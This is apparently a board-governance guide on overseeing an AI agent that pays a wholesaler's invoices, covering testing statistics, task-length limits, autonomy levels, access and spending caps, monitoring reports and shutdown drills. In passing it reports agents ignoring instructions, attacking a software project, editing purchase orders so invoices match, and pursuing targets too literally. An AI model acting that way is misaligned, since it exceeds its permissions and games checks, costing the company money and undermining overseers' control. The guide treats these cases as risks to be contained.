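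The wholesaler's own test is more useful because it shows whether the agent can handle these suppliers' muddled invoices in this warehouse system. The wholesaler can sort its tasks into a few ranges of length, count the failures in each, and treat the longest range that passes as the agent's horizon. It doesn't need to fit a curve as METR does.

The length of the tasks a company delegates to AI is the quantity its board can control most directly. But someone has to estimate that length, and a manager who wants to avoid a review has a reason to guess low. Timing a few experienced clerks on each kind of task would settle most disagreements about the estimates. Those times aren't directly comparable with METR's, because METR's come from people new to the work.

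A limit on unattended running time is the easiest to enforce, since software can pause the agent when the time is up. But an agent that takes a minute to pay each invoice can still make 480 payments in eight hours, so the board also needs to limit the number of actions.

The wholesaler can use all four for different purposes. The board limits the length of tasks delegated to the agent, and the wholesaler uses its own tests to decide which lengths to allow. A limit on hours and payments keeps the agent from repeating a mistake indefinitely. The wholesaler uses the published horizon only to decide when to review the policy.

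### What success rate does the invoice agent need?

The answer depends on what failures cost:

expected monthly loss = N × f × (1 − c) × L

- N is the number of tasks in a month.
- f is the share of tasks the agent gets wrong.
- c is the share of those failures that other controls catch in time.
- L is the average loss from a failure they miss.

The wholesaler pays about 8,400 invoices a month, so planning for 10,000 leaves some room for growth. If the agent gets 1% of those 10,000 wrong, it makes 100 failures a month. If the controls catch 90% of the failures, they miss ten, and at $5,000 each those ten cost the company $50,000 a month.

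A 99% success rate is too low for a board that accepts $50,000 a *year* in losses from payment mistakes, because this agent's expected losses would be twelve times that limit. With the same controls, the agent could fail on only about one in 1,200 invoices. With better controls, it could fail more often. If the agent failed on 0.4% of invoices and the controls caught 98% of the failures, the expected loss would be $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year. The wholesaler's policy uses that failure rate and that catch rate.

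Companies can easily overestimate how many failures they catch. If reviewers missed 30% of failures, as volunteers did in the search experiment where targets were rare, the agent with a 1% failure rate would cost $150,000 a month instead of $50,000.

The board should also ask how often the clerks fail on the same invoices. If their mistakes already cost more than $50,000 a year, either the board's limit is unrealistic or nobody has been measuring the losses.

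Rare disasters are also easy to miss in an average. One $3 million fraud every ten years averages $25,000 a month, about six times the $4,000 from ordinary mistakes. An agent could process thousands of normal invoices correctly and still fall for that fraud. So under this policy, a person confirms every change of bank details by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, however well the agent does in tests.

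### How many test tasks are enough?

If an agent's true success rate is p, its chance of completing n independent tasks without a failure is pⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is at least p, the company needs enough tasks to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p), rounded up

The table also shows how many tasks the company needs if it allows one failure.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Tasks with no failures | Tasks with one failure |
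|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.6% | 748 | 1,185 |

In a note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is close to the 299 in the table. The wholesaler would probably use old invoices and treat what the clerks paid as the right answer. But clerks make mistakes, so someone senior should review every invoice where the agent and the old record disagree.

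These tests are hard to pass. An agent that succeeds exactly 99.6% of the time has only a 5% chance of processing 748 invoices without failing. One that fails a tenth as often, once in 2,500 invoices, has only a 74% chance. Managers will therefore be tempted to adjust the agent slightly and test again until it passes. An agent that is not quite good enough, with a 5% chance of passing each time, would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts. The company should set the number of tasks and allowed failures beforehand, and use new invoices for any repeat test.

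The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Running 75 invoices ten times each provides less evidence than 750 independent tests, because an agent tends to get the same task right every time or wrong every time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Even 748 different invoices would be weak evidence if they all came from one supplier in one week. The wholesaler should draw them from a whole year and include credit notes, part deliveries and foreign currencies.

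They also have to be representative, and a random sample can easily miss rare events. If one invoice in 2,000 comes with a fraudulent request, a sample of 748 has about a 69% chance of containing none. The company could write its own fraud attempts and test those separately. But if the agent resisted 59 different ones, that would only show with 95% confidence that it resists at least 95% of such attempts. The phone call is needed mainly because a fraudster could still profit if one attempt in twenty succeeded.

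The company should test its controls in the same way. To show that they catch 98% of errors, the controls must catch 149 planted errors without a miss. If the company plants four a day, which keeps errors rare enough to be realistic, the test would take almost two months.

### Bands of task length for the invoice agent

| Time for an experienced clerk | Example | Test on the company's own tasks | Permission and approval |
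|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 minutes | An invoice that matches its order | 748 with no failures | The agent pays. The finance chief approves each kind of task before it starts. |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | A part delivery with missing paperwork | 59 with no failures | The agent investigates. A clerk reads the documents and pays. |
| 2 to 8 hours | A dispute over several invoices | 14 with no failures | The agent drafts a settlement. An accountant checks it before anything goes to the supplier. |
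| More than 8 hours | A year of disputed bills | Set for each project | Only with the board's approval, and with a person checking the work at least once per day of human work. |

The first line is at 30 minutes because the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found ends there. The wholesaler should move the line if its own results show a drop somewhere else. The eight-hour line reflects a judgement that nobody should build more than a day's work on a mistake before someone has had a chance to notice it. It is not based on a measurement.

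Longer tasks need a lower success rate because the agent only drafts work on these tasks, and a failed draft mostly wastes staff time. It can't make payments in the longer bands because routine payments have already used up nearly all of the $50,000 the board accepts in losses. Suppose a dispute takes an accountant four hours and checking the agent's draft takes one. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the accountant redoes the rest, the accountant spends an average of 1.8 hours per dispute. That saving is real only if the accountant reads the original documents and not just the agent's summary.

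Passing a test opens a band of task lengths only for the kind of task tested, because length is a crude guide to difficulty. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run its models. Similarly, an agent that handles part deliveries well may handle import duties badly, even if both tasks take a clerk the same amount of time.

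A board can also check the table against Zheng and colleagues' five levels of permission, which range from an agent that acts only when a person calls it to one that runs operations under a general policy. At the middle level, "eyes on", the agent acts, but a person approves each action, the company can reverse it, or the damage is limited in some other way. Zheng and colleagues expect most real uses to stay at or below this level. Paying an invoice without approval would go beyond it, unless the company held each payment long enough to cancel it. The wholesaler therefore gives the agent the most freedom on its easiest tasks, which is why those tasks need the largest test.

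A limit on running time covers the first band. The agent stops after four hours or 200 payments, whichever comes first, and resumes only after someone has checked 20 random payments against the original documents. If the agent is getting 10% of payments wrong, that sample has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong payment. If it is getting 1% wrong, the chance is only 18%. The check will therefore usually catch a mistake that affects many payments, such as a misread currency, but miss occasional ones. From Friday evening to Monday morning, the agent may prepare payments but not send them.

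Once the agent is in use, its live results soon become better evidence than the test. At 10,000 invoices a month, a failure rate of 0.4% means 40 failures. If the controls catch more than 40 in a month, the agent goes back to drafting payments until managers know why.

### How quickly does the policy go out of date?

Whenever the vendor changed the model, the wholesaler's agent would go back to drafting until the new model passed the tests. Evans and colleagues also recommend reassessing an agent after any material change in its autonomy, the systems it can reach or the setting it works in.

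The rest of the policy becomes outdated even if the wholesaler's model stays the same. As AI improves, vendors propose longer tasks and managers want to accept them. Fraudsters also get better tools, so a test with last year's fake letters becomes too easy. The longest published time horizon is a reasonable rough signal of these changes, since it doesn't depend on which model the wholesaler uses.

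Estimates of how fast that signal moves differ. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), while Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for METR's earlier data from 2023 onwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

| Doubling time | Growth in a quarter | Growth in a year | Time to reach four times today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (Faisal) | 1.8 times | 10 times | 7.2 months |
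| 129 days (Metavert) | 1.6 times | 7 times | 8.5 months |
| 4.8 months (*WeirdML Time Horizons*) | 1.5 times | 5.7 times | 9.6 months |

A board could have its approval lapse when the best published horizon reaches four times its level on the day of the vote. A much lower trigger would often go off by accident, because a single model's horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the horizon starts at a working week, four times that is roughly a working month. At the fastest rate in the table, the horizon would reach that level in about seven months, so the board should schedule a review six months after the vote, at its second quarterly meeting. The fixed date also protects the company if METR publishes nothing new in the meantime.

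Managers need a warning before then, because new tests take time to prepare:

warning level = trigger level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

If preparing the tests and the board papers takes three months, and someone checks the published horizon once a month, the lead time could be as long as four months. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.16-fold in that time, so for a threshold of four times the starting level, the warning level is 4 divided by 2.16, or about 1.9 times the starting level. The horizon would reach that level in a little over three months. A rise of that size could still be noise, but a false alarm only means that managers prepare the tests early.

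Checking the horizon once a quarter would lengthen the lead time to six months and lower the warning level to about 1.3 times, which almost any new model could reach. Horizons also rise in jumps. By Cotra's figures, the horizon more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and a jump that size would pass the warning level in a day.

All these dates assume that past growth continues. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, makes similar projections and describes its dates as extrapolations. Slower growth would do the wholesaler little harm, since the board would only be reviewing a policy that still worked.

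Reaching the trigger does not raise any limit, because a band should open only after the AI passes on the company's own tasks. The eight-hour line may not need to change, because it depends on how much unchecked work the board will tolerate.

### Objections to limits based on time

A harmful act can take seconds. Changing a supplier's bank details takes a clerk about a minute, so it falls well inside the band where the agent works alone, and no limit on task length would have stopped the $3 million fraud. Boards therefore also need separate rules on access, spending and irreversible actions, and should write them first. A length limit addresses slower harm, such as when an agent misunderstands a dispute in the first ten minutes and spends the equivalent of two days building on the error.

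People can also split long tasks to stay under the limit. A manager could cut a two-day dispute into sixteen one-hour pieces, each in a band that needs only 59 successful tests. If the agent completes each piece correctly 95% of the time and nobody checks in between, it gets the whole dispute right only about 44% of the time. The policy should therefore measure length from one human check to the next. Pieces that use each other's results count as one task unless a person checks the work between them, even if different agents do them. The day's 400 invoices don't depend on each other, so they still count as 400 short tasks and are covered by the limit on running time.

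Splitting a task with proper checks is a good idea and may make the agent more accurate. In four experiments, Zhao had two AI models do the same first steps as part of a shorter task and a longer one. Average accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task every time. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of material the models had to read, which suggests giving the agent only the documents it needs for each piece. The tasks were artificial ones that a computer could score step by step, so the effect on supplier disputes could be smaller or larger.

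An agent's capability doesn't show its intent. Mythos 5's time horizon does not explain why it attacked a stranger's software project, and a more capable model might behave better. But a limit on task length is useful for the same reason that a company sets a signing limit even for a finance manager it doesn't suspect of theft. The limit caps the damage whether the manager is dishonest, careless or deceived. The wholesaler can also test for bad conduct by scoring how the agent reached its answer. If the agent edits a purchase order to make an invoice match, it fails the run even if it pays the correct amount. One such act in live use should suspend the agent in every band, whatever its success rate.

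A sharp line can be useful even when the error bars are wide. METR's intervals are very wide, and ErnestScribbler found that they widen by 14% after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This would be a strong reason not to copy a published horizon into a policy, but the wholesaler's lines only set what it permits. A $10,000 signing limit is just as arbitrary, since a payment of $10,001 is hardly more dangerous, yet companies find such limits useful because everyone knows when to ask for approval. The tests allow for uncertainty by requiring 95% confidence. Task lengths are uncertain too, so a dispute that might take seven hours or ten should go in the higher band.

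The objection is stronger if managers treat the threshold as a boundary between safe and unsafe tasks. A clerk who thinks 25-minute tasks are safe will probably check them less carefully, and the controls will then catch fewer than the 98% of failures assumed in the calculation.

### Should the board or management set the number?

The main argument for having the board set the limit is that executives can have an incentive to raise it. The finance chief who wants to remove the clerks gains from a higher limit, and may also supply the evidence that it is safe. Permission also tends to loosen gradually, and putting the number in a board resolution makes each change visible. Boards already decide the company's risk appetite, which includes how much it may lose.

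Managers know the work, however. Few directors could say whether a part delivery takes a clerk 20 minutes or 50, and a board that knows little about AI might base its threshold on a headline about AI doing week-long tasks. Boards also meet too rarely to respond when the vendor replaces a model between meetings. If directors set every band themselves, they may defend details they should question, and managers may feel less responsible for the results.

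The wholesaler's board should set the $50,000 annual loss limit, the eight-hour threshold and the trigger for a new review, because those determine how much risk and unchecked work the company will accept. Managers should set the shorter bands and run the agent day to day. Someone outside the finance chief's team, such as the internal auditor, should choose the test invoices and report the failures directly to the audit committee.

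Managers should be free to tighten any limit the day they see a problem. They should be able to loosen a limit only after the agent passes a test, and they should need a board vote to go beyond eight hours. A finance chief who wants the agent to start on a two-day dispute before the next board meeting can still split the work into pieces and have an accountant check each one before the agent continues.

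## What other limits and checks can a board require?

A board can require limits on what an AI agent may open, change and spend, a staged release, and continued checks afterwards. Limits on access and spending can stop harms that happen in seconds, which a limit on task length would miss. Much of the published advice on these measures comes from firms that sell related services, and most of it rests on argument rather than measured results.

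### Two ways to grade an agent's freedom

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rate an agent's autonomy by what its user still does. They treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. To show this, they describe one agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping its model and tools the same and giving it the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user opens. At level 4 the agent does nearly everything, and mainly asks the user for passwords and approval of the report's format.

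Zheng and colleagues grade what a company permits, from A1 to A5. They score capability separately, from C1 (a model that recognises patterns when someone calls it) to C5 (a system that could run a whole supply chain).

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: the human's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: does the planning and calls on the agent for help | Hands on: calls the agent for one small task at a time |
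| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over at any time | Instructions on: gets advice from the agent and carries out every action |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Eyes on: approves the agent's actions, or can reverse them or limit the damage |
| 4 | Approver: resolves problems and signs off important actions | Mind on: sets the goal and limits, but doesn't approve each step |
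| 5 | Observer: reads the logs and has only an emergency off switch | Mind off: writes the policy under which the agent decides |

The same number can mean different things in the two schemes. When the wholesaler's clerk approves each payment with a click, Feng and colleagues would put the agent at level 4, because the user is an approver. Zheng and colleagues would put it at A3, because a person still approves the action. A board that banned agents "above level 3" would forbid this arrangement under the first scheme and allow it under the second, so it should describe in words what agents are permitted to do.

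The higher grade suits this case better because a clerk with 72 seconds per invoice does little more than click. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as dangerous as one that needs none.

Zheng and colleagues give more guidance on choosing a permission level. A reviewer first assesses what the system can do, which sets the highest level the company may consider (a C4 system can have at most A4). The reviewer then decides whether the risk at that level is acceptable, based on how much harm is possible, whether someone could undo it and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, the reviewer considers a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

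ExxonMobil, where Zheng and colleagues work, gave two systems less freedom than they could technically handle. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job from a general instruction (C4), but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves the important steps (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but it may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

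Each agent in the data-repair system reached only C3, but the combination reached C4. The same could happen at the wholesaler. One agent might read suppliers' emails, another update their records and a third pay them. Each looks fairly harmless alone, but together they could pay a fraudster.

### Certificates that lapse when the agent changes

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate. The developer would choose a level and write an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would then run its own tests on a working copy of the agent before issuing the certificate.

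One possible test starts with the agent working alone on a set of tasks. If it scores below a pass mark, a person offers approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until it passes. The agent's autonomy level depends on how much help it needed.

This test doesn't separate capability from permission, as Feng and colleagues do elsewhere. An agent might need help because its developer designed it to ask, or because it isn't good enough to finish alone, and the test would give it the same grade in either case. With a better model, the weak agent could finish alone even if no one had decided to give it more freedom.

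A board can already use the proposed renewal rule, under which a certificate would cover one set of tools in one setting and a change to either would void it. For example, connecting the agent to a tool that edits a database would require a new certificate even if the model stayed the same. The wholesaler already sends its agent back to drafting when the vendor changes the model, and it should do the same when staff connect the agent to a new system.

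### Limits on access, spending and actions that nobody can undo

The wholesaler can protect itself against false letters about suppliers' bank details by giving the agent read-only access to supplier records. Even if a letter fools the agent, the money still goes to the real supplier.

The supplier database should enforce this limit, because an agent may ignore its instructions, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. If access is set up correctly, an agent without permission to edit a record can't change it, even if it ignores its instructions.

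AI agents often have more access than their work requires. Evans and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that may also have the technical access to approve expenses. They recommend giving each agent only the access it needs, and only for a limited time. EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a 'heartbeat'* (2026) adds that agents should not be able to grant themselves further permissions. EY would also limit how fast an agent makes changes and how many it can make at once.

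Spending limits reduce the damage when access limits fail. Suppose the bank sends no more than $50,000 a day to any one account on the agent's orders. Losing $3 million to a single fraudulent account would then take 60 working days, and the real supplier would very likely complain before then. This cap would not stop an attacker who controlled the agent from paying many accounts at once, so the bank should also pay only accounts on a list the agent can't edit.

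The bank could also hold the agent's payments until the next working day so that staff could cancel a wrong one, but this only helps if someone checks the payments before then. Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, calls for pause points where a person must authorise high-stakes actions. That makes sense for a new supplier or an unusually large invoice. If a person had to authorise every payment, the clerk would again have 72 seconds for each.

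An agent can cause harm without exceeding any of these limits. Sharma describes a purchasing agent that bargains so hard that an important supplier collapses. Similarly, Evans and colleagues describe an agent that shortens customers' waiting times by cancelling their unresolved requests. Both agents pursue their targets too literally. Directors can ask what target each agent has and what a person who cared only about that target might do to meet it.

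### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Doctors check its work less and less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
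|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Not given |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. At every stage, a patient answers questions and scans their face, and the system produces a plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Because the task does not change, a limit on task length would not distinguish between the stages.

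KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the pilot also limits the system to treatments that go on the skin, and that the system passes decisions about other medication to clinicians. The state receives monthly reports on how many patients the company has served and what happened to them.

These targets are a sensible minimum, but the samples are small. If none of 500 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, at 95% confidence. A system that agreed with doctors on 95 of the first 100 prescriptions might disagree on one in ten over the long run. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can show whether the system agrees with doctors, but they probably reveal less about side effects in new patients.

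The agreement target also needs a comparison, because two doctors who see the same patient won't always choose the same treatment. Two physicians independently review each of the first 100 cases, so Nolla could publish how often they agree with each other. If they agreed only 90% of the time, a 95% target for the AI would be hard to interpret.

Utah used similar stages in an earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% of later ones. The wholesaler's policy likewise requires a separate test for each kind of task.

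The earlier pilot also caused a dispute. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) told the state that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of the licensing board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). When the state developed the acne pilot, it included members of the licensing board. The wholesaler's equivalent would be to consult the clerks and the internal auditor before the agent makes its first payment.

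The wholesaler could also copy the practice of setting a minimum length for each stage. Its agent would get through 748 invoices in two days, but a supplier might take a month to notice a missing payment and complain. Each stage should last long enough for such complaints to arrive. Someone other than the finance chief should approve the move to the next stage, and the company should decide beforehand which failures would return the agent to an earlier one.

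### A register of agents and a one-page report

After an agent is deployed, directors need to know whether its access, model and owner are still those they approved. A register can record these, along with the agent's spending limit, its last test and the person who can stop it. Singapore's framework for agents recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the user or agent that supervises it, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. Staff can then trace an action to whoever is responsible.

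With a register of AI agents, the board would see how many agents the company runs and how much freedom each has. A register fails when it contains only the agents that people chose to report. To find the others, the internal auditor can start by checking every account that logged into the payment or supplier systems last month against the register. Entries also go out of date when an agent's owner changes jobs, so the company should update the register before the owner leaves.

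Sandlin and colleagues suggest that boards track the number of unauthorised AI tools that audits find. They also suggest indicators such as spending on AI and employee engagement, but none that counts how often an AI system is wrong. A report on agents should put failures near the top. For the wholesaler, one page a quarter could cover the following, with invented figures:

| Item | Example | Directors should ask why if |
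|---|---|---|
| Agents on the register, and others found by searching | 6 and 1 | Nobody searched |
| Payments made, and failures found | 25,200 and 101 | More than 0.4% failed |
| Losses that controls did not prevent | $10,000 | The year's total may pass $50,000 |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | 247 of 252 | They caught fewer than 98% |
| Changes to models, access or limits | One new model; agent drafted for nine days during tests | The agent kept paying before it passed the tests |
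| Exceptions that managers allowed | 2 | The same exception keeps recurring |
| Incidents and near misses | One false letter, caught by a phone call | Several quarters pass without any |
| Time needed to stop the agent in the latest drill | 6 minutes | It took over 10 minutes, or there was no drill |

The right-hand column matters because figures alone can reassure directors without showing them when to worry. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog post on AI governance, four specialists similarly propose a few quarterly indicators, each with a rule for when managers must escalate, such as when the company uses AI for something the board has ruled out. The post quotes Nora Denzel, lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, who uses the term "vibe governance" for companies that have a policy and a training course but can't show that their controls work.

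Even this report is unreliable if the finance team can record the agent's mistakes as suppliers' mistakes. The internal auditor should check a sample of the figures and have space in the report to note any disagreement.

### Escalating incidents and stopping the agent

Some incidents are too urgent for a quarterly report. The wholesaler could require managers to tell the internal auditor the same day if an agent does anything outside its permissions. Within a day, managers would also report any loss above $10,000 to the chair of the audit committee, and any loss above $50,000 or possible breach of the law to the whole board.

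Escalation fails when the person who judges an incident's severity would also take the blame for it. A rule based only on financial loss also misses warnings, since an agent that edits a purchase order to match an invoice may not have cost the company anything yet. Directors should therefore see a count of the incidents that managers considered too small to escalate, with a few examples.

The clerk on duty needs the authority to stop the agent mid-task without asking anyone. Evans and colleagues want companies to be able to stop an agent immediately without specialist technical knowledge, and to test this as they would any other business continuity measure. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) suggests directors ask whether managers have tested their methods for overriding and shutting down agents.

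An abrupt stop can cause mistakes. If the agent has sent a payment but not yet marked the invoice as paid, the clerk who takes over may pay it again. The stop should therefore leave a list of unfinished tasks, as well as cut off the agent's access to the bank and to email. It also has to stop any other agents that the first one has started. EY recommends detailed logs, so that staff can work out what happened, and ways to undo changes.

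People may also hesitate to use the stop. A clerk who reacts to a false alarm could delay hundreds of payments, and if the company blames that clerk, other staff will learn to wait. The board can ask how often staff have used the stop outside drills. If nobody has used it in a year, the agent may be very reliable, or staff may be afraid to stop it.

### Internal audit and outside assurance

Internal auditors are employees who test the company's own controls and usually report to the audit committee. They can test the $50,000 cap by trying to exceed it. They don't have to be as fast as the agent to do this, so the test can work even if Sharma and Ahmed are right that audits after the fact come too late for systems that work at machine speed.

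Sharma also proposes a drill in which managers defend one of an agent's important decisions as if a court had demanded an explanation. If they can't trace the decision to a defined objective and a human's intention, the company should not be running the agent. The auditor should choose the decision at random, since managers would pick an easy one. The company also needs logs of what the agent opened and changed, because the agent's later explanation of its reasons could be wrong.

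The board should see which controls failed and how long managers took to fix them. Internal audit works badly if the auditors don't understand the agents, or if the finance chief controls the audit budget.

Outside assurance can mean hiring a firm to test particular controls, or having an outside certifier check whether the company meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, which Sharma calls an emerging baseline, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments.

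The board then sees a certificate and a statement of which parts of the business it covers. The certificate doesn't give any agent's success rate, and a wholesaler with excellent procedures could still have an agent that falls for false letters. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would be more informative here, because each would cover one agent with particular tools in a particular setting.

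KPMG recommends independent assurance for some higher-risk systems, though it has an interest in that advice because it sells assurance. KPMG also warns in its guide that it may be unable to provide some of the services described there to companies whose accounts it audits.

### Contracts and insurance

Evans and colleagues suggest that contracts with AI vendors include the right to audit, notice of changes and clear terms on liability. The wholesaler's vendor may not be able to promise notice of changes if it buys its model from another company.

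Notice is useful only if the company has time to act on it. If the vendor gave two weeks' notice and the wholesaler needed a month for its tests, the agent would have to spend two weeks drafting payments. A better contract would let the wholesaler keep the old model until the new one passes. The board should see how many agents run on models that a vendor can change without notice. A small buyer may not be able to negotiate better terms, in which case it should give the agent less freedom.

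Utah used its bargaining power to get a liability term from Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company bars it from using its terms for patients to limit its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The wholesaler could ask for a similar term covering wrong payments. That would help it recover money, but its directors would still be responsible for how they oversaw the agent.

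Insurance also helps only after a loss. Sharma tells boards to check their directors' and officers' insurance and says, without giving figures, that many policies don't account for harm by agents and that most boards are probably underinsured. Such insurance pays for claims against directors and would not normally repay $3 million that an agent sent to a fraudster. The wholesaler would need crime or cyber insurance for that, and a policy that covers payments by a deceived employee may not cover payments by a deceived agent. Directors should ask the insurer to state in writing whether it would cover that exact case, rather than accept a list of policies.

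### Where the guides agree and differ

The best-known guides for boards come from professional bodies and advisers, but Singapore's framework comes from its government. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The World Economic Forum published Sharma's article but says the views are Sharma's alone.

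| Guide | Who should handle AI | What the board should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlin and colleagues, for the National Association of Corporate Directors | Existing committees, with a technology committee if reviews show a gap | Get updates as often as every two weeks; make sure every director knows the basics |
| KPMG | Mainly the audit committee for financial reporting | Question managers about limits, tests and shutdown |
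| Evans and colleagues, at MinterEllison | A dedicated AI risk management committee alongside the usual risk process | Agree on bright lines; be more involved in the short term |
| Sharma, on the World Economic Forum's website | No committee named; one executive answers for each agent's actions | Require pause points, a search for unofficial agents, an insurance review and a drill |
| Singapore's framework, as Mondaq describes it | Decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, with clear duties for each | Written for organisations in general |

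All five sources want companies to decide who is responsible for AI, and the four that focus on agents also want limits on what agents may do. The sources differ more on human approval. KPMG accepts that people will move from approving each action to supervising the system as agents become more reliable, provided the company makes that change deliberately and tests it. Evans and colleagues, Sharma and the Singapore framework all want a person to approve certain actions. A company can do both. For example, it can stop approving routine invoices once it has good enough evidence that the agent handles them reliably, and still have a person confirm every change of bank details.

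The disagreement over committees is partly about wording. Evans and colleagues don't specify whether directors or managers would sit on their AI committee, so it could exist alongside the board committees that Sandlin and colleagues prefer. The specialists on the CLS Blue Sky Blog more firmly favor spreading the work over existing committees instead of creating a new one.

For the wholesaler, the audit committee is probably enough, because the invoice agent's main risks are payment errors and fraud. An insurer whose agents decide claims has a stronger case for a separate committee, since legal, customer and staff problems could otherwise be handled in three different places. Either way, the whole board should see the failures, so that the other directors don't leave every question to the committee.

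### Is there evidence that these tools reduce harm?

The guides by Sandlin and colleagues, KPMG, Evans and colleagues, EY and Sharma support their advice with reasoning, examples and, in some cases, surveys of what boards do. None compares harm at companies that used a control with harm at similar companies that didn't. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Singapore updated its framework in May 2026 with case studies of how organisations had applied it. Case studies can show that a control is practical, but they rarely show what would have happened without it.

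Zheng and colleagues write that ExxonMobil's two systems show that their framework manages risk effectively. But they give no figures for errors or incidents, and they leave a wider evaluation to future work. The two cases show only that the company could apply the framework.

Utah's earlier prescription pilot has produced some data on outcomes. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that, in a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions, the reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. This is mildly reassuring, but the data cover only reported incidents and don't show whether doctors would have made fewer mistakes with the same renewals.

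Evidence on human approval is more direct but less encouraging. In experiments, people missed many rare errors and often accepted a computer's wrong suggestions. The case for access limits rests mainly on how they work, since an agent can't change a record it has no means of editing. This reasoning is stronger than expert opinion, provided someone tests that the limit works. Registers and board reports can reduce harm only if people act on them.

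The wholesaler could get better evidence by running its own test. For one quarter, it could randomly select half of the agent's payments for a one-day delay and a clerk's review, and send the rest immediately. It would also plant 126 errors in each half, using bank accounts it controls. If its controls caught 90% of the planted errors without the delay and review and 98% with them, they would miss about 13 and three errors respectively, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The board could then compare the losses avoided with the cost of the clerk's time.
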